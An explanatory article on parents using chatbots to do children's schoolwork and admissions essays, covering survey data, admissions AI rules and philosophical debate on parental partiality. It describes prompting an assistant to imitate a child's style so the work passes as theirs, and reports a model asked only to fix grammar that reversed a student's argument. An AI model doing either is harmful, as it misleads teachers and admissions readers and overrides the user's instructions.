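# Parents using AI to complete children's schoolwork and admissions essays

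## What parents ask chatbots to do for their children

Parents have long helped with schoolwork by explaining a sum, finding a book or fixing the spelling. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ("assistants" for short) let parents do more. An assistant can produce a finished worksheet, history essay or university application essay in about a minute, in prose close to the child's own, and the child can hand it in as their own work.

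Whether a parent may fairly ask an assistant to do a child's work, and whether the assistant should comply, depends a good deal on the task. Each piece of work has an evaluator, the teacher, examiner or admissions reader who judges it and relies on it being the child's. Evaluators want different things from different tasks, and misleading them can do almost no harm or can deprive another applicant of a university place.

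### A worksheet, a history essay and an application essay

A seven-year-old has fallen asleep over a worksheet with a dozen subtractions to do and two sentences to write about the life cycle of a frog. At half past ten at night, the parent gives a chatbot a photo of the worksheet and asks for the answers, planning to copy them out in pencil. The teacher will look it over in the morning but won't grade it.

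Ungraded homework of this kind exists mainly for practice. In *Is AI Helping Kids Think or Thinking for Them?*, written for the US family-advice nonprofit Common Sense Media, Murphy (2026) says much of the value comes before the answer, in trying something, getting it wrong and working out why. Teachers also use homework to see what children understand, but Abhishek Baxi, a technology writer and parent in New Delhi, observes in Mint that a perfect paragraph on the water cycle doesn't show them this. If AI completes the frog worksheet, the child misses one evening's practice and the teacher learns a little less about who needs more help with subtraction. Hardly anyone outside the family is affected, unless enough sheets come back correct that the teacher moves the whole class on too early.

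A fifteen-year-old has an essay due on the causes of the First World War, and it counts towards the year's history grade. The parent gives the assistant the title and marking criteria and asks for a 1,200-word essay that is good enough for a high mark but not so good that it looks odd.

Schools grade work done over days or weeks because a timed exam cannot test everything. *A review of GCE and GCSE coursework arrangements* (2005), by QCA, then England's exam regulator, gives the fullest official account of the reasons. It covered GCSEs, which pupils take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18. The regulator argued that coursework is often the most valid way to assess extended writing and research skills, and that it lets pupils study a topic in depth and take responsibility for their own learning. GCSE history coursework then consisted of two assignments totalling 2,500 to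 3,000 words, worth a quarter of the result, and both teacher and pupil had to confirm that the work was the pupil's. In a US high school today, the mark for an essay feeds into the course grade, which goes on the transcript, so colleges rely on the essay as well as the teacher. It also affects classmates, most clearly where the teacher marks pupils against one another or the school ranks them.

Last, a parent asks for a 650-word application essay in the voice of a seventeen-year-old. The essay is for the Common Application, an online form that lets a student apply to many US colleges with one set of answers. The main essay answers one of several broad prompts, such as one about an obstacle or a belief the student came to question. Admissions readers already have the grades, and often test scores and teachers' letters, so they read the essay to learn things like what the applicant cares about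 and how they write about themselves.

British universities ask for a less personal essay than the Common Application does. Applicants send one personal statement through UCAS, the shared admissions service, to up to five courses. Since the round for 2026 entry, they have answered three set questions, in 4,000 characters total, about why they want to study the subject, how their schooling has prepared them for it, and what else they have done to prepare. A parent who commissions a personal statement mainly misleads the reader about the applicant's interest in the subject and readiness to study it, rather than about what the applicant is like as a person, as with a Common Application essay.

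In both countries, the essay may help decide where the child spends the next three or four years. A selective course has a limited number of places, so if the essay gets the child in, another applicant misses out. Parents cannot always look up what a college permits. Kaplan (2025) surveyed more than 200 US admissions officers, and 68% said their institution had no policy on using AI to write the essay.

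### How an assistant imitates a child's writing

Parents don't need technical skill to do any of this. *Characterizing LLM-Based Family Education through the Lens of Activity Theory* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the abilities of large language models, the systems behind these assistants, that matter when families use them. Users can state a task in ordinary language. They can also add a few examples of how to do it, called few-shot prompting, and the model will follow them without further training. The model takes the earlier conversation into account, and newer models accept images as well as text.

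For the history essay, a parent might first photograph the assignment sheet, which gives the model the question, the length and often the marking criteria. The parent then pastes in two or three of the child's old essays and asks for a new one in the same style. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word, based on everything already in the conversation. If the old essays have short sentences, start every other paragraph with "Another reason" and misplace apostrophes, the new essay is more likely to do the same. The first draft is usually too polished. The parent can then tell the model that the child would never write "multifaceted", or ask for a weaker conclusion, and the model revises the essay.

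Parents who want a better mark tend to ask for the child's voice with somewhat better arguments, because a faithful copy of a fifteen-year-old's writing would include its weaknesses.

Application essays add a difficulty because samples of a child's writing show the child's style but very little about their life. If the parent describes a summer job or a grandfather's illness, the model can build an essay around it, but the reflections on what it meant will still come from the parent or the model. If the parent supplies no story, the model will either ask for one or make up plausible details. The essay can therefore misrepresent what happened as well as who wrote it.

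### How common it is

Researchers have measured children's own use of assistants fairly well. The best source is a survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, which questioned 1,458 teenagers aged 13 to 17 and one parent of each in autumn 2025. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 54% of the teenagers had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork. One in ten said they did all or most of their schoolwork with such help, 21% some of it and 23% a little. Of the teenagers surveyed, 48% had used a chatbot to research a topic, 43% to solve a maths problem and 35% to edit something they had written. The answer "all or most" could come from a teenager who checks every answer with a chatbot or from one who copies every answer.

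Heavy chatbot use was more common in poorer homes. One in five teenagers in households with incomes under $30,000 did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, compared with 7% in households with incomes of $75,000 or more.

Teenagers' use of chatbots for schoolwork has clearly grown, though the headline comparison exaggerates how fast. *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (The Star, 2026) compares Pew's new figure with 13% for 2023 and 26% for 2024, but those earlier surveys covered only ChatGPT. More recently, *New research finds AI is a schoolwork assistant for most teens* (Zimmermann) put the share at 70%, based on a Common Sense Media survey of 1,017 US teenagers published in August 2026.

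That survey also provides more direct evidence of who does the work. According to Fowler's *AI isn't just doing students' homework. It's doing their thinking*, 63% of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork used it to get an answer rather than work one out. A quarter used the answer unchanged, and 31% rewrote it to sound like themselves. But 77% also used AI without asking for an answer, so many do both.

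More parents accept chatbots for help with schoolwork than for completing it. In the Pew survey, 58% of parents were fine with their teenager using a chatbot for help with schoolwork, 23% were not, and 15% were unsure. *Teens Say They Should Be Able to Use AI to Complete Assignments* (Klein, 2026) reports a survey of 1,244 parents in which 52% thought it unethical to rely on AI to complete assignments and only 32% thought it innovative and worth encouraging. Teenagers split almost exactly the other way. The difference in wording, between getting help and completing assignments, probably explains much of the gap between 58% and 32%. British opinion shows the same pattern more sharply. In a YouGov poll of 2,221 UK adults, described in DJS Research's *Nearly 90% of adults consider it ‘unacceptable’ to complete school assignments entirely* (2025), 89% objected to students completing coursework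 entirely with AI, but opinion was divided 46% to 44% on using it to improve grammar and punctuation.

What parents allow at home can differ from what they approve of in a survey. Public First's *Parent Voice Project launches latest report* (2026) describes a poll in England in which 57% of parents believed their child used AI for homework, up from 47% ten months earlier. In focus groups, one Birmingham father said he had let his son use it a couple of times for subjects in which he did not expect the boy to do well, such as philosophy, because that way "he can just get it done". Another said his son changed a few words that looked suspicious. By choosing to allow AI for some of his son's work, the first father went some way towards making the request himself.

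No one knows how many parents make this request. Pew surveyed a parent from every household in its sample about whether the teenager used chatbots, whether the two of them talked about it, and which of the teenager's uses the parent would accept, but did not ask about the parent's own use. The EDU Ledger reports that more than half of parents now use AI to research colleges, which is ordinary and useful, but the figure doesn't show who writes the essay. No good survey yet seems to cover whether parents have used an assistant to produce work that a child then handed in. Academic research has not filled this gap either. Luo and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of language models in family education and found that the work centred on parents and children learning together. They judged the evidence across different families and purposes to be limited.

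The remaining evidence is qualitative, and can show why a parent might ask a chatbot for help but not how many do. In a column in Mint, Baxi argues that AI entered homework "through parents first, not the children". The uses Baxi describes are mostly harmless. Parents brainstorm, simplify instructions and generate practice questions, and Baxi uses a chatbot to quiz an eight-year-old on books that Baxi has not read. The child's teacher had asked the class, in passing, not to use AI for the summer homework, though the slides setting out that work had Google Gemini watermarks. Baxi followed the rule, and the boy did the work in pencil.

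Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Division of Labor and Collaboration Between Parents in Family Education*, interviewed 18 Chinese parents of children in the first three years of school. They open with a scene close to the frog worksheet, in which a mother at the kitchen table late at night explains the same problem again and loses patience. Besides taking time, homework has to be planned and tracked, and the child has to be calmed down. In China, the mother usually does this work. Many of the parents also complained of craft projects and other non-academic tasks that schools send home. A parent who asks an assistant to finish the sheet may want the crying to stop more than they want correct answers. The researchers chose people who tutored often, had run into difficulties and had already used AI products, so the interviews cannot show how typical these experiences are. They studied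 how AI might ease relations between family members, which they argue should take priority over automating the task, and did not focus on parents who hand in a chatbot's work.

### Parents who did the work before chatbots

Some parents were doing their children's coursework long before chatbots could. For QCA's 2005 review, the polling firm MORI telephoned 400 parents of 14- to 16-year-olds. Of these, 63% had helped with GCSE coursework in some way, most of them with a small part of a single piece. Half had given occasional advice and 37% had checked spelling or grammar. Five per cent, or about 20 parents, had drafted some of the coursework. For A levels the figure was 1%, which was just one of the 84 parents surveyed. The true figures may well be higher, since parents had to admit this to a stranger on the telephone.

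A US poll from early 2019 found similar rates. The New York Times and the research firm Morning Consult surveyed 1,136 parents of 18- to 28-year-olds, according to KTVU's *Poll*. 101.3 KISS FM's *Survey Suggests Parents Are To Blame For Kids' Lack Of Life Skills* (2019) reports that 11% had helped write an essay or school assignment and 4% had written all or part of one. These were parents of adults, so the figures do not apply directly to younger teenagers' schoolwork.

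Much larger numbers circulate, but they deserve less trust. Stop Homework's *New Survey* (2008) reported that 43% of 778 parents surveyed for a homework website had done their children's homework at least once. Six years later, WTOP's *Parents, are you doing your child’s homework?* (2014) presented the same figure as a recent finding and dropped the words "at least once", which made the help sound habitual. MadeForMums' *The parents who do all their children’s homework* reported that one parent in six did all the homework, based on a survey for an education trade show. Companies commission surveys like these to get their names into the news. The results do suggest that finishing a young child's worksheet was never rare, which is plausible even without them.

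Families with money could also hire someone to help with application essays. Education Week (2024) reported that US admissions coaches typically charged $60 to $349 an hour, and that one firm charged $1,500 to $4,800 for help choosing topics and as many rounds of extensive written comments as the essay needed.

In England, concern about who was writing coursework helped to change the exams. Soon after its review, QCA proposed ending unsupervised coursework in most GCSEs, including history. Tes' *GCSE coursework axed* lists parents doing the work among the reasons, along with internet cheating and a belief that coursework favoured girls. Two-thirds of teachers had wanted to keep coursework.

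## When help becomes doing the child's work

Whether a parent has helped or done the child's work depends on the assignment as well as on what the parent did. Some of the parents MORI telephoned in 2005 had advised on coursework, others had checked the spelling, and a few had drafted part of it. Most people would say that only the parents who drafted had done the child's work. But correcting the spelling would also be doing the child's work if the assignment were a spelling exercise rather than a history essay.

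Help becomes substitution when a parent, directly or through a chatbot, does the part of a task that the child is meant to practise or be tested on. Anything else is help, however much of it there is. If a child chose and argued for the causes in an essay on the First World War, the essay is still the child's, even if a parent found the library books, typed up the handwriting and fixed the printer.

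The purpose that matters is the evaluator's, because a tired parent can easily decide that a worksheet is pointless. The instructions, marking criteria or week's lessons usually make that purpose clear. Many tasks have several purposes, so a parent may do the child's work in only one part, for instance by writing the sentences about frogs while the child does the subtractions. How much of the work the parent does also varies. If an assignment asks for four causes of a war, a parent who supplies one has done perhaps a quarter of the thinking.

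The definition is weakest when the purpose of the work is unclear, because evaluators don't always say what they are testing and sometimes change it. According to College Essay Advisors, a US advice firm, Duke University has stopped scoring application essays on writing style because it can no longer trust them to reflect the student's own ability. Its readers now look for content and insight into the applicant. A parent who polishes every sentence of a Duke essay is therefore doing less of the work that readers judge than before, though few parents would know that.

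### Four other tests

Families and admissions offices often rely on simpler tests, such as who wrote the words. Karen Richardson, Princeton's dean of admission, quoted in College Essay Guy's *Navigating College Applications with AI* (2025), reminds applicants that they sign to confirm the work is "yours alone". This test is easy to apply and rules out a 1,000-word essay from a chatbot, but it doesn't rule out cases where a parent talks through the whole argument while the child writes it down.

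Another test is whether the child can explain the result. Penn's *Integrity and AI Use in the Admissions Process* tells applicants to the University of Pennsylvania that an essay isn't ready if they couldn't explain how they arrived at it or discuss it in their own words. Caltech uses a version of this test for applicants who submit research projects. They upload their projects to a chatbot, which interviews them on video for the faculty to review (Gecker, 2025, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*). A good explanation is evidence of understanding, but a bright seventeen-year-old could learn in an evening to discuss an essay that a parent wrote. A seven-year-old may also subtract correctly without being able to say how. Penn treats explanation only as a minimum, and its question about how the applicant arrived at the essay is harder to get around,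 because an honest answer might reveal that a parent wrote it.

Others ask whether the evaluator permitted the help. An authorship rule is an evaluator's stated or understood rule about how much help is allowed. Breaking one can be wrong even when nobody has substituted for the child, especially if the applicant has signed a declaration of compliance. But evaluators can permit substitution or forbid harmless help, and they often have no rule at all, as Kaplan found with AI and the application essay.

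The last test is whether the family would be willing to tell the evaluator. Ethan Sawyer, the coach behind College Essay Guy, asks what an applicant would feel proud to say if an admissions officer asked how they had used AI. The parent who copies out a chatbot's answers in pencil so that the teacher won't notice fails this test. But willingness to tell depends on how the family expects the evaluator to react, and that reaction depends on more than what the helper did. Klein (2024), in *1 in 3 College Applicants Used AI for Essay Help*, describes an experiment by foundry10, a US education research organisation, in which everyone read the same part of an application essay. Some heard that ChatGPT had helped to brainstorm, refine and polish it, some that a paid coach had done the same, and some that the student had worked alone. They rated the student who worked alone highest, and the student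 who used ChatGPT as less ethical, authentic and likeable than the one who used a coach. A family aware of this attitude would have more reason to hide the chatbot than the coach.

### Hard cases

The tests give the same result for an essay written entirely by a chatbot and handed in against the rules, but different results for the cases below. "Yes" means the work counts as the child's own under that test.

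| Case | Purpose | Words | Explanation | Permission | Willing to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A six-year-old dictates a handwriting exercise to a parent | No | Yes | Yes | Often unstated | Yes |
| A parent corrects the spelling in a history essay | Yes, unless spelling earns marks | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| A parent suggests which story to tell in an application essay | Depends who decides what it meant | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |
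| A chatbot rewrites the child's own draft | Depends what survives | No | Usually | Often not | Often not |
| A disabled child dictates to a scribe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not |
| A homeschooling parent sets an essay, writes most of it and grades it | No | No | Perhaps not | Yes | Yes |
| Parents write the statement a private school asks them for | Does not apply | No | No | Yes | Yes |

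When a six-year-old dictates a story about a dragon and a parent writes it down, the child has done the task if the teacher wanted a story, but the parent has done it if the teacher wanted the child to practice forming letters. Only the purpose of the task distinguishes the two cases. In both, the words are the child's, the child can explain the story, and the parent would happily write "dictated" at the top of the page. That note would keep the teacher from being misled, but a child who was meant to practice letters would still have missed the practice.

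A school that grants a disabled child a scribe has decided that the child's work should not test handwriting, so someone else can do the handwriting without defeating the work's purpose. The work is still the child's as long as the scribe writes down what the child says and doesn't improve the argument. A family's willingness to disclose the scribe is a poor guide to whether the help is cheating, because the family may not want to tell a college about the scribe if that would reveal the disability.

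The tests usually give the same result for corrected spelling. If the marking criteria give a few marks for spelling, a parent who corrects every misspelling has earned only those marks in the child's place.

Suggesting a story is harder to judge, because an application essay is partly a test of what the applicant thinks is worth telling. Robert Penman, who leads undergraduate admissions at UC Davis, advises applicants in the University of California's *Shaping your personal narrative* to start from what they want the reader to know about them. A parent who asks "what about the summer at the garage?" reminds the child of an experience but leaves the child to decide what the reader should know. If the parent also says what the summer taught, the reader will learn what the parent thinks, even if the child writes every word and can explain it fluently.

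Klein reports a borderline case. A high school senior called Makena had to describe a class she would want to teach as a professor, and had no idea what to say. She gave an AI tool her intended major and some favourite topics, chose one of the courses it listed, and wrote the essay without further AI help. She felt she had written it "100 percent", and the words were hers, but the tool supplied the idea the essay required, which she then chose and developed. That is a small substitution, and several colleges allow it. She spoke to the reporter on condition that only her first name appeared, so it isn't clear how willing she would have been to tell the colleges about the AI's help.

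Two of the tests, permission and willingness to tell, don't work for homeschooling. A parent who sets, helps with and grades the work has permitted all the help and knows about all of it, so these tests can't rule any of it out. The purpose of the work still can, because if the parent wanted the child to practise building an argument and then built it, the child has had no practice. If the grade later goes on a transcript, a college admissions reader relies on it without knowing who did what.

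Some private schools ask parents for a statement of their own about the child. The parent is supposed to write all of it, so a test that looks for the child's words or explanation doesn't apply. The statement should still reflect what the parent knows, however. Penn tells teachers that their recommendation letters carry weight because they reflect direct knowledge of the student, and a school presumably wants a parents' statement for a similar reason. A statement still conveys that knowledge if a chatbot fixes the grammar, but not if the chatbot makes up the observations.

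### When a chatbot edits a draft

Parents who would never have a whole essay written for their child may feel comfortable asking a chatbot to tidy up one the child wrote. Researchers can measure whether the tidied version keeps the child's ideas.

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 100 American adults wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers assigned 45 to write without a chatbot and let the other 55 use one however they liked. Of those 55, 28 had it write little or none of the text and 27 relied on it heavily. Heavy use was associated with a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on the question. Significantly more of the heavy users also said their essay was less creative and not in their voice.

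The trial randomised access to the chatbot, but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong view on money and happiness may be more likely to let the chatbot write for them and more likely to end up neutral, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole difference.

The researchers' other experiment avoids this problem and comes closer to what parents do. They took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving comments from a human expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three chatbot models and asked for anything from a general revision to grammar corrections only. They then compared the results using software that represents each text as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. The students' revisions shifted these numbers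 a little, in various directions. The models' revisions shifted them much further and mostly in the same direction, even when the instructions asked for only minimal edits.

Such software also reacts to style, so a large shift in the numbers does not necessarily mean that the argument changed. The models also had some reason to go beyond their instructions, because the expert's comments covered content as well as grammar. But in one published example, a student had written that since the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to fix the grammar, a version of Claude Haiku reversed the student's reason, writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. It also dropped "perhaps" and added a condition about implementing the cars efficiently.

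A teacher marking that essay would be judging an argument the student never made. The loss could be worse in an application essay, because a seventeen-year-old's "perhaps" may be exactly what the admissions reader wants to see. A parent can avoid most of this problem by asking the chatbot to list the mistakes and letting the child correct them.

### What admissions rules allow

The Common Application's rule has the widest reach. Applicants certify that everything they submit is their own work, factually true and honestly presented. A separate fraud policy, reproduced in Brown University's *Integrity in the Application Process*, forbids applicants from intentionally passing off as their own another person's thoughts, language, ideas, expressions or experiences, or the "substantive content or output" of an AI system. The wording about people is, if anything, broader than the wording about AI.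 Under this policy, a parent who writes the essay would make the application fraudulent even without using AI.

Colleges add their own rules. Caltech's *Undergraduate and Graduate Admissions AI Policy* lists ethical and unethical uses of AI, and *Why NOT to use AI in Your College Essays* (Toffelmire, 2024) quotes a similar list from Cornell. The University of California has its own application, and its *Statement of Application Integrity* encourages applicants to consult parents, counsellors and teachers, provided the result reflects the applicant's "independent thinking and writing". British applicants can consult UCAS's *A guide to using AI and ChatGPT with your personal statement*.

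| Body | Allows | Forbids | Human helpers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common App | Gives no list | Passing off another person's ideas or words, or AI's substantive content, as one's own | "Another person"; parents and paid editors not named |
| Brown University | AI for spelling and grammar | Any other use of AI on application content | Only through the Common App wording |
| Cornell | AI for researching colleges, brainstorming topics, and checking grammar and spelling | AI for outlining, drafting or writing | Not named |
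| Caltech | AI for spelling and grammar, for questions that start off brainstorming, and for research on applying | AI for outlining, drafting, translating or replacing the applicant's voice | A "trusted adult", as a comparison; paid editors not named |
| University of California | Advice from parents, teachers and paid counsellors; AI for structure and readability | Submitting text that is not the student's own | All three named |
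| UCAS | AI for ideas, structure and readability | Copying all or a large part of the statement from AI | Not named, though the declaration covers any other source |

The American rules mostly agree about drafting. Notre Dame warns that text drafted by AI can lead to a withdrawn offer or expulsion, and The Daily Pennsylvanian (2026) reports that Yale treats using substantive content from AI as application fraud. The rules differ more on using AI for ideas. Cornell and Northwestern let applicants brainstorm essay topics with AI, Caltech mentions only questions or exercises to start brainstorming, and Brown permits nothing beyond proofreading. An applicant who sends the same main essay to Cornell and Brown therefore has to follow Brown's rule.

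In two places the rules fit badly with the purpose of the essay. Caltech forbids using AI to translate an essay the applicant wrote in another language, although the experiences and reflections would all be the applicant's. The ban makes sense only if Caltech also wants to see how applicants write in English, which would be reasonable, but Caltech doesn't say so. UCAS, by contrast, allows too much. Applicants must declare that no other source, including AI, provided their statement, and the guide warns them against using AI text as the final version. Yet it recommends Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, for turning a few bullet points into the first draft of a paragraph. The statement is so short that one paragraph can be a sizeable part of it. The advice is consistent with those rules only if the applicant then rewrites what Copilot produced.

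Penn is clearest about the limits on human help because it applies the same standard to people and AI. Applicants may talk an idea through with a parent and have a person or a machine proofread their essay, but an essay that "someone else wrote" breaks the applicant's certification just as an AI-generated one does. A parent who read only Cornell's or UCAS's advice on AI might conclude that editing by hand has no limits.

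### Human editors and chatbots

In practice, colleges have been more lenient about human help than about AI. They permit paid coaches, and Klein reports that nearly a quarter of the students admitted to Harvard's class of 2027 had paid a private admissions consultant. Makena's father edited all of her 70-odd essays. A college that lets a consultant outline an essay but forbids using a chatbot to do so needs a reason for the difference.

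One possible reason is that a good coach writes comments in the margin and hands the draft back, whereas a chatbot usually returns a finished text. The self-driving car essays offer some support, because the human versions came from students who had revised their own work after reading comments. But the experiment compared chatbots with authors and did not test human editors. Parents can also type changes straight into the document, much as the chatbot did, and a chatbot can act like the coach by only asking questions. The difference between commenting and rewriting justifies a rule about who does the rewriting, whether the helper is a person or a machine.

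A better reason is that chatbots make essays alike. Toffelmire, who used to read applications for the University of Southern California, was reading scholarship essays as a volunteer when one struck her as generic. A few applications later she read an eerily similar one, then several more. This fits what Abdulhai and colleagues found when models from three companies shifted essays in a common direction. Parents editing their children's essays would at least change them in different ways. An admissions office that has to tell applicants apart can reasonably be stricter about AI rewriting on that ground alone, but this doesn't justify letting a parent or consultant write the essay.

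Jennifer Rubin, who led the foundry10 research, says colleges cannot check what help an applicant received from a person or from a machine, and that it has "always been on the honor system". Enforcement is therefore no reason to treat human help more leniently than AI help. Price is a reason not to, since consultants charge far more than chatbots. In slides from 2023, University of California admissions staff suggested that AI might even level the playing field for students who cannot afford paid consultants.

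Caltech asks applicants to consider whether it would be ethical for a trusted adult to do what they are asking of ChatGPT. For example, a teacher could check the spelling but could not write a draft for the student to tweak. Georgia Tech similarly tells applicants to treat AI as they would a human collaborator. Caltech's rules are slightly stricter than this comparison suggests, because many teachers would happily help a student outline an essay, and Caltech doesn't let applicants use AI for that. The comparison still gives the right answer for a parent who wants to write the essay, because a draft by a parent or a paid coach replaces the applicant's own work just as a chatbot's does.

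## What parental love permits: the case for favouring one's own child

A parent can know perfectly well that a chatbot's essay would replace the child's own work and still feel entitled to ask for one. Few such parents would defend cheating in general. They would say that this is their child, and that looking out for their child is what parents are for. Spelled out, the defence has four steps:

1. Parents may give their own child's interests extra weight.
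2. That includes giving the child advantages that other children lack.
3. A well-written essay is one of those advantages.
4. So a parent may get an assistant to write it.

Philosophers call the extra weight parents give their own child "partiality", and hardly anyone rejects it outright. A parent who hears their own child and another child crying in a playground goes to their own first. People disagree about how much more partiality allows, and the four steps move quickly from comforting a child to misleading an admissions reader.

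### Why parents may put their own child first

Morality often seems to require impartiality, because a stranger's child matters as much as one's own. Strict impartiality would require a parent with a free evening to spend it on whichever child in town would benefit most, and that child would probably be someone else's.

The usual answer is that people also have agent-relative reasons, which hold for one person because of that person's own ties. A mother has a reason to help her son with his history essay that her neighbour doesn't have, and the neighbour has the same kind of reason to help her own daughter. *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange's survey of the debate, illustrates the resulting permission with someone who gives two units of happiness to an old friend even though a stranger could have had five. Most people think parents also have a duty to favour their own children, so a father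 who divided his attention equally among all the children in the street would be failing his own.

Philosophers disagree about where these reasons come from. Bernard Williams traced them to what he called ground projects, the commitments that give a life its meaning. On this view, morality would ask too much if it required people to drop such a commitment whenever strangers could gain more. In a famous example from Williams, a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning. If he stops to check that morality permits him to choose his wife, Williams thought, he has had "one thought too many". Raising a child is a ground project for many people, but Lange points out that a parent can't give up a child without wronging someone, whereas a person whose project is playing the drums can.

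Samuel Scheffler looked to the relationship instead. He first defended a general permission to give one's own concerns extra weight, and later argued that valuing a relationship for its own sake means seeing it as a source of reasons to do things for the other person. Niko Kolodny tried to explain which relationships have this effect, and Brewer-Davis, in *Partiality and the Significance of Shared History*, illustrates Kolodny's answer with two travellers. One gets help on the road from a series of strangers and owes each of them thanks only until he has repaid them. The other gets exactly the same help from a single companion and ends up with a lasting reason to care how that companion fares. Kolodny says this reason for loyalty "resonates" with the reasons for gratitude created by the separate acts of help, but is not merely their sum.

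Brewer-Davis objects that Kolodny never explains why a history with one person should amount to more than the separate encounters in it, and suggests that people who deal with each other for years shape each other's minds. This fits parents well, since a seventeen-year-old daughter and her parents have been influencing each other all her life.

All of these accounts support the first step of the parent's defence, but none sets a limit on how much a parent may help. Williams's account may even permit too much, since a parent could make getting a son into Yale their ground project.

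Some philosophers question whether parents may favour their own child at all. Shelly Kagan argues that nobody can justify a permission to do less than the best for everyone. Peter Railton, by contrast, thinks people should usually favour those close to them because the world happens to go better when they do. A parent, for example, already knows which part of long division makes a child cry, which a stranger would have to find out.

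Railton's kind of defence covers only favouring that does some general good. Children everywhere would read better if every parent listened to their own child read for ten minutes a night. But if every parent had their child's application essay written for them, colleges would have the same number of places and know less about the applicants. An impartialist can therefore approve of the reading and object to the essays. Anyone who thinks parents have their own reason to favour their child, regardless of the general good, needs a different argument for where to set the limit.

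### Bedtime stories and elite schools

*Legitimate Parental Partiality* (2009), by the philosophers Brighouse and Swift, is the most careful examination of whether caring more about one's child justifies giving that child advantages. Parents plainly must feed, shelter and protect their children. In a later article, Swift says the harder question is what they may do beyond that.

Brighouse and Swift start by asking why societies should have families at all, when state-run institutions might treat children more equally. They answer that families provide relationship goods, benefits that only a close relationship between parent and child can provide. Children get a particular adult's loving attention, the security of having someone with a special duty to care for them, and a sense of connection with the family's past. Parents get a kind of intimacy they can't have with other adults, and the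 role of looking after the child's interests, including the child's interest in growing up to rely on their own judgement.

Brighouse and Swift use the bedtime story as their model of a favour that a family needs in order to have these goods. A father who reads to his daughter shares a small space with her, calms her down, gives her his whole attention, and starts conversations they will come back to later. The story may also help her overtake her classmates, but Brighouse and Swift would still protect it, because a ban on stories and everything like them would leave little of the relationship.

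Brighouse and Swift's contrasting case is an expensive private school that parents choose to improve their child's chances in the competition for good jobs. Such a school can deprive other children of a fair chance, which Brighouse and Swift define as having similar prospects to children with similar talent and motivation. Parents can't defend this by appealing to the value of family life, because they can love, protect and get to know their child without the school.

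Bedtime stories pass this test because of what they do for the relationship between parent and child, not because their effect on inequality is small. Discussing the pair's later book, *Family Values*, in Prospect's *If you're an egalitarian, how come you help your kids with their homework?* (2014), Swift says that in present-day society things like bedtime stories produce more inequality than simple inheritance does.

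Parents can reply that loving a child includes wanting the child's life to go well, so paying for a good school is an act of love too. Brighouse and Swift accept this, and add that a bicycle from one's parents means more than the same bicycle from the state. But they think acting on this wish matters much less than the close relationship it depends on. A father who pays for school and a nanny but is never at home lacks the relationship that would have made his generosity special. Parents therefore lose something real when they are not allowed to pass on an advantage, but not enough to outweigh other children's fair chances. Swift tells Prospect that parents would have grounds to say that a ban on reading bedtime stories to their children reflected a misunderstanding of the parent-child relationship, but no grounds to say the same of a ban on leaving them property.

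Brighouse and Swift refine their argument in two ways that matter for homework. First, an advantage sometimes does carry a relationship good, as when a boy goes to the school that his father and grandfather attended. They then ask whether the family could get the same good in a way that disadvantages other children less, and they think it usually could. Second, parents who checked every kindness for its effect on equality would find it hard to be spontaneous, relaxed or loving. Brighouse and Swift give occasional help with homework as an example of a kindness that parents shouldn't have to check. They don't extend this to choosing an elite school, because parents make that choice deliberately.

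Their argument is mainly about what a state must leave parents free to do, and they warn that it will disappoint a parent hoping to learn what she may do for her own children. A sensible state might permit many things that parents shouldn't do, and nobody proposes to prosecute a parent for completing a child's worksheet. But they do distinguish favours that the value of family life supports from those it doesn't, and a parent who appeals to love to defend having a chatbot write her child's essay is claiming that this favour is one of the supported ones.

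### Philosophers who would allow more, and less

Freiman, in *Poverty, Partiality, and the Purchase of Expensive Education*, would let parents buy unequal schooling. Freiman argues that if the state stopped them, parents who want an edge for their children would spend the money on tutors, dance lessons or a house near a better school. Employers would still have to choose between applicants, so they would give more weight to whatever differences remained. Freiman compares them to the manager of a decathlon team who picks athletes by sprint time and vertical leap. If every athlete runs the same time, the manager has to choose by leap alone. Freiman also argues that expensive schools teach people things that help the economy, and so eventually help poorer children, while the other ways of competing might teach less.

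This may well be right about schools, but it doesn't justify a parent having a child's essay written for them. Freiman rests the case on the skills that private spending on schools creates and their benefits for everyone else, not on parents' freedom to do as they like for their children. Pupils learn to write better essays from a tutor, but not from having a parent get the essay from a chatbot.

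Thomas Nagel's *Equality and Partiality* (1991) offers a different case for letting parents favour their own children. Nagel argues that everyone sees life from both a personal and an impersonal standpoint. A father's own daughter matters more to him from the personal standpoint, though he can see from the impersonal one that every child matters equally. Institutions can relieve some of this conflict by providing for everyone impartially, through means such as taxes and public services, which leaves people freer to favour their own families at home. Nagel doubted that anyone had yet found an arrangement that satisfied both standpoints.

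The strongest form of this view, which O'Brien (2022) describes in *Children, Partiality, and Equality* as a division of moral labour, holds that justice governs only how society arranges its major institutions. Individuals must comply with those institutions and support them, but are otherwise free to live their own lives, so bedtime stories raise no question of justice. Philosophers still dispute whether institutions and individual conduct can be separated so clearly, which is partly why O'Brien sets the idea aside. Yet even this view, which is about as generous to parents as any, would not permit a parent to send an examiner someone else's essay. Fair marking and fair admissions are part of the impartial work that institutions do, and the parent would be interfering with the arrangement that left them free to favour their child at home.

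O'Brien thinks Brighouse and Swift already concede too much to parents, and argues that egalitarians should take seriously a view that puts equality ahead of partiality. Douglas (2015), in *Parental partiality and the intergenerational transmission of advantage*, raises the subtler problem that advantages tend to outlast the child who first receives them. Douglas cites an estimate that the correlation between parents' and children's years of schooling in the United States is 0.46 (0 means no link and 1 a perfect one). A parent who improves a son's education may therefore also advantage great-grandchildren they will never meet. Closeness to the son doesn't obviously justify that, and a place at a selective university is the sort of advantage that families hand down.

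### An evening on the draft and an essay from the chatbot

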